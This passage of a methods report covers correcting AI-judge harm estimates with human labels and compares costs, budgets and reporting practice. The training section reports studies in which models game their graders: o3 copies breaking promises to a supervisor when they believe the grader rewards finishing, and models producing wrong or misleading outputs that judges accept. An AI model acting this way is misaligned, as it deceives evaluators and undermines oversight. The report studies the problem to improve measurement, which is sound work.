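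The method certifies one of the judge's error rates but does not estimate how often attacks occur. Still, a certified limit would fix the main weakness of correcting by precision. If the judge in the running example were certified to miss at most 10% of harmful responses, the precision-corrected 4.5% would imply a true rate between 4.5% and 5%. The limit would have to be certified on responses similar to those in the test.

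### How laboratories and institutes check their judges

Anthropic's Petri uses judges mainly to select conversations for human review. In its first large trial, Petri tested 14 models with 111 scenarios covering behaviours such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. According to Anthropic, the judges score each conversation on several safety-related dimensions and pass on the most concerning ones. Reviewing those conversations can catch false alarms and find serious failures quickly, but it can't show how much misbehaviour the judges missed.

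Research institutes have concentrated on tools for testing judges. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents the regression framework by Dubois and colleagues as a way to assess a judge while answering the evaluation's main question, without a separate validation study. In February 2026, RAND researchers released software for testing judges, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026).

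Governments are also developing guidance on automated testing. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026, and noted that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises on designing, running and debugging automated evaluations. An AI model often does the grading in these evaluations.

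## Choosing between the routes for a given use and budget

Statistical correction adjusts an average, so it helps people who act on averages. It can't identify which 95 of the 185 flagged responses in the running example are harmless, so anyone who acts on single verdicts depends on the judge's own accuracy.

| Use | What has to be right | Main tool | Where human labels help most |
|---|---|---|---|
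| Harm rate for a release decision | One average | Statistical correction | A random sample from each verdict group |
| Ranking of models | Differences between averages | Correction with labels for each model | The close pairs |
| Filter on single outputs | Each verdict | A better judge | Choosing the prompt and threshold |
| Reward in training | Each verdict, while the model changes | A better judge | New outputs after training |
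| Monitoring | Changes over time | Raw score for alarms, correction for the level | A few new outputs every week |

### A harm rate for a release decision

Suppose the evaluator in the running example rewrites the judge's prompt, which raises specificity from 0.95 to 0.98 and leaves sensitivity at 0.90. False alarms fall from 95 to 38, and the raw score becomes

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

The standard 95% interval for 2,000 responses is now 5.3% to 7.5%, which still excludes the true rate of 5%. The table compares the two prompts, and every method except the raw score uses 200 human labels.

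| Method | Old prompt (specificity 0.95) | New prompt (specificity 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, error | +4.25 points | +1.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, 20 harmful and 180 harmless labels | ±3.9 | ±2.6 |
| PPI++, random labels | ±2.4 | ±2.0 |
| Weighted shares, 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | ±1.7 | ±1.6 |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 | ±3.0 |

PPI++ estimates are centred on 5% with either prompt. With the old prompt, the evaluator would need about 290 labels to reach a margin of 2.0 points, so rewriting the prompt saves about 90 labels. With weighted shares, it saves only about 20.

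The new raw score is typically off by 1.5 points, about as much as an average of 200 human labels would be. But the evaluator can't know the error is this small without human labels, because the raw score would have fallen just as far if, under the new prompt, the judge had stopped flagging 57 of the harmful responses and kept every false alarm.

A release decision sometimes needs only an upper limit on the true rate. The raw score is at least the true rate times sensitivity, so the true rate is at most the raw score divided by sensitivity. That gives an upper limit of 10.3% with the old prompt and 7.1% with the new one. But the evaluator needs a trustworthy lower limit on sensitivity. If that lower limit comes from 10 harmful responses and is only 60%, the old prompt's upper limit rises to 15%.

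### When the prompt matters more

Rewriting the prompt helps far more when the judge starts out nearly useless. If the original prompt flags 30% of harmful responses and 25% of harmless ones, J is 0.05 and the raw score is 25%. Rogan-Gladen then has a margin of more than 100 points, and PPI++ has a margin of 3.0 points, no better than the human labels alone. Weighted shares have a margin of 3.3 points, because splitting the labels evenly between the two verdicts wastes some of them.

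If a new prompt makes this judge perform like the one in the running example, the same 200 labels give a margin of 1.7 points with weighted shares. Reaching that margin without a judge would take about 620 random labels, so rewriting the prompt saves more than 400. Gao's weakest judge also had a J of 0.05.

### Ranking several models

If a judge has the same error rates on every model, its raw scores are too close together but in the right order. If its false-alarm rates differ by 2 percentage points between two equally harmful models, their raw scores can differ by almost 2 points. Ruling out a difference that large in false-alarm rates would take about 900 labelled harmless responses from each model, if the judge's specificity is near 0.95.

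Labeling some of each model's outputs and using PPI++ is cheaper. With 200 labels per model and true rates near 5%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is 3.4 points with the old prompt and 2.9 with the new one. Either margin is small enough to separate a model at 5% from one at 10%, but not from one at 3%. Ten models would need 2,000 labels, so the evaluator should use most of them on close pairs that a decision depends on and report the other close pairs as ties. Fiedler warns that near-ties are fragile even when the judge seems equally accurate on both models. He also recommends keeping answers to the same question paired when computing the interval.

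### Filtering single outputs

The prompt rewrite that barely changed the PPI++ margin makes a large difference to a filter. It cuts the number of harmless responses blocked from 95 to 38 and raises the share of blocked responses that are harmful from 49% to 70%. Calibration can at most add a probability to a yes-or-no verdict, and it gives all 185 responses flagged under the old prompt the same 49% probability of being harmful.

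That probability does help set a threshold. If letting a harmful response through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful. If the judge returns graded scores, the developer can use human labels to find which score corresponds to that chance and set the threshold there.

If people review everything the filter flags, they can release the false alarms, but they never see the 10 harmful responses it missed. In that case, the developer should tune the prompt for sensitivity and accept more false alarms, as long as the reviewers have time to read everything flagged.

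### Rewarding a model in training

Each verdict also matters in reinforcement learning when a judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to single verdicts would widen the gap between the two possible rewards from 1 to 1.18, but every response the judge misjudged would still get the wrong reward.

A reward also has to distinguish between responses. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to each request and learns from their relative rewards, so it learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives two responses in a group the same reward, and how often the whole group ties. If a judge flagged 9.25% of responses independently, 46% of groups of eight would contain no flags, so all eight responses would tie. A graded score can provide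 more information for training than a yes-or-no verdict of similar accuracy.

The larger difficulty is that training changes the outputs being judged. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow what they believe their grader rewards in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

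| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests of a different kind, which involved neutral choices of code style, though the evidence was mixed on some tests.

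Højmark and colleagues' result suggests why a judge's error rates may change as the model it scores is trained, although they did not measure those rates. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the kinds of output a model produces. A model that learns what its judge rewards will produce more of the outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge is meant to reward harmless responses, these are harmful outputs that it misses, so its sensitivity falls even though the judge hasn't changed.

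Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a similar decline. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems and learned from the verdicts of a judge that saw no reference answers. A positive is a correct answer, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts is a false positive, and the decline is in specificity.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
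| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction correctly estimates the untrained model's accuracy at 21% when it uses the judge's error rates measured before training. With the same error rates, it estimates the trained model's accuracy at roughly 90%, but the true figure is 20%.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. A larger Qwen model accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 77% after, and a Gemma model went from 76% to 92%. When three judges from different families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou had kept the model from reasoning in order to hold its accuracy low. When the model could reason, and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 to 13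 points.

Debiasing the judge worked in a case where statistical correction would have failed. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. It still accepted almost no wrong answers when its scores were used as the training reward. This method relies on each problem having one right answer, so it does not transfer directly to judging harm.

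Better judges may only delay the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger reference judge by learning to produce outputs that mislead judges. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with an AI judge. Developers should therefore have people label a new random sample of the model's outputs after training. Even these labels describe only how the model behaves in the test, so a model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty would look honest to human labellers too.

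### Monitoring over time

For monitoring, the raw score is better than the corrected rate at detecting changes. If a team judges 2,000 new responses every week, a week-to-week change of 1.8 points in the raw score is unlikely to be chance. With the old prompt, that corresponds to a change of about 2.1 points in the true rate. Two weekly PPI++ estimates with 200 new labels each would have to differ by 3.4 points for chance to be as unlikely an explanation.

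But the raw score gives the wrong level, and it also moves when the judge or the style of the responses changes, so the team needs some labels every week. Fifty labels a week would give a four-week PPI++ estimate with a margin of about 2.3 points, if the rates stay roughly stable. Lee and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which one fixed calibration set is used to correct every new batch with Rogan-Gladen. This arrangement is suitable when both the model and the judge stay the same.

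The team can improve the judge's prompt along the way. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) allows both the judge and the rule for choosing which responses to label to change in response to past data. Each new estimate then needs labels that played no part in the change. The team should also run the new prompt on an earlier week's responses, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the new prompt for a change in the model.

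### What verdicts and labels cost

AI developers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. The judge costs below assume that each verdict uses 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, including some reasoning. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40. Both companies halve the price of many models for work that can wait. In Soumik's comparison, a rubric or an instruction to reason needed one call per item, swapping the order needed two, and a vote over three runs needed three.

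Prices for human labels vary much more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid $416 for labels on 5,000 short TikTok comments, or about 8 cents each. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of ambiguous uses of "they", people took one to two hours to label 100 examples. Crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 usable ones, because the study also paid workers whose answers it discarded. Locally recruited students cost $69 per 100 examples, but less than crowdworkers per usable example. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) paid about $18 an hour, while Unell and colleagues cite up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists.

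| Item | Labelling hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 verdicts, GPT-5.6 Luna | – | $1.30 |
| 2,000 verdicts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | $12 |
| 2,000 verdicts, Claude Fable 5.2 | – | $48 |
| 200 responses, two crowdworkers each, 2 minutes per label at $18 an hour | 13 | $240 |
| 200 responses, one specialist, 5 minutes per label at $500 an hour | 17 | $8,300 |

Even the most expensive judge here costs only as much as having crowdworkers label 40 responses, so an evaluator should usually try a stronger judge before buying many labels.

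Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the share of judged outputs that people should label. For yes-or-no verdicts it is

share to label = √[(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × d / (t(1 − t) − d)]

where t is the true rate and d is the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. If d is larger than about t(1 − t), the rule is to drop the judge and label everything. In the running example t(1 − t) is 4.75%. The old prompt has a d of 5.25%, so it fails, while the new prompt has a d of 2.4% and passes. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and labels at $1.20 per response, the evaluator should label about 7% of the judged outputs. A margin of 2 points then costs about $320, compared with $550 for human labels alone.

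This rule applies to a correction that gives the judge's scores full weight, as plain PPI does. PPI++ still gains a little from the old prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version in which more labels go to outputs the judge is likely to get wrong. They caution that the best policy depends on quantities the evaluator doesn't know at the start and has to estimate from early labels. With the new prompt, 30% of flags are mistaken but only 0.5% of passes are, so a flagged response should be about 7.5 times as likely to be labelled. About 68 of 200 labels would then go to flagged responses.

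### Working within a fixed budget

For a single harm rate, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what margin the decision needs, and calculate how many human labels alone would provide it: 3.84 × t(1 − t) / margin², with a guess for t. For a rate near 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is 456. If that is affordable, label by hand and skip the judge.
2. Make the cheap improvements first. Put the labellers' rule in the prompt, ask for reasoning before the verdict, fix unreadable verdicts and try a stronger judge.
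3. To compare two prompts, run both on every response and label a random sample of those on which they disagree. On all other responses they are both right or both wrong. The old and new prompts above disagree on 57 responses, and if 20 of those all prove harmless, the new prompt is clearly better.
4. Stop tuning when another improvement would save fewer labels than it takes to test.
5. Freeze the prompt, then draw a new random sample from the flagged responses and another from the unflagged ones. Use these labels only for the correction.
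6. If the corrected margin is no narrower than the same number of human labels would give alone, drop the judge and spend the rest of the budget on random labels.

Step 4 will often end the tuning early. The rewrite from 0.95 to 0.98 saves 20 to 90 labels, so spending 100 labels to find it would use more labels than it saves on a one-off measurement. The search would be worthwhile for a filter, or for a test that the developer repeats every month.

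The labels in step 5 have to be new because tuning selects for luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on 200 labelled responses, 190 of them harmless. Each prompt has a true specificity of 0.95, so it should raise about 9.5 false alarms. If the prompts err independently, the luckiest of the ten will raise only about 5, and its specificity will look like 0.974. Rogan-Gladen would then give

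(0.0925 + 0.974 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.974 − 1) = 7.6%

instead of 5%. PPI++ would also come out too high, by about a point, because the chosen prompt flags fewer of the labelled responses than of the others. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the confidence interval would not account for it.

### What to report

Fiedler ends his paper with a checklist for any evaluation that uses an AI judge:

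- Say whether the figure is raw or corrected, and name the correction.
- Say whether it is one model's rate or a comparison, since comparisons need more.
- Give the size of the calibration set, and say whether each model had its own. Justify any sharing.
- Give a confidence interval, and say which sources of randomness it covers.
- Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
- For comparisons, give the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
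- If these figures look bad, make a weaker claim. Choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable estimate is no remedy.

Reports of safety measurements also need to give the judge's version and full prompt, how many prompts the evaluator tried, and whether the correction used separate labels. They need to state the rule for what counts as harmful, who applied it, and how they settled disagreements. A developer should disclose whether the model was trained on verdicts from this judge or a similar one, because such training may make older error rates useless.

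For the running example with the new prompt, a short statement could read: "An estimated 5.0% of responses were harmful (95% interval 3.3% to 7.5%, PPI++). The judge flagged 6.4% of 2,000 responses. After we finalized the prompt, two people labelled 200 random responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 9 of the 10 harmful responses (interval for sensitivity 60% to 98%) and did not flag 186 of the 190 harmless ones (interval for specificity 95% to 99%). The model was not trained on this judge's verdicts."
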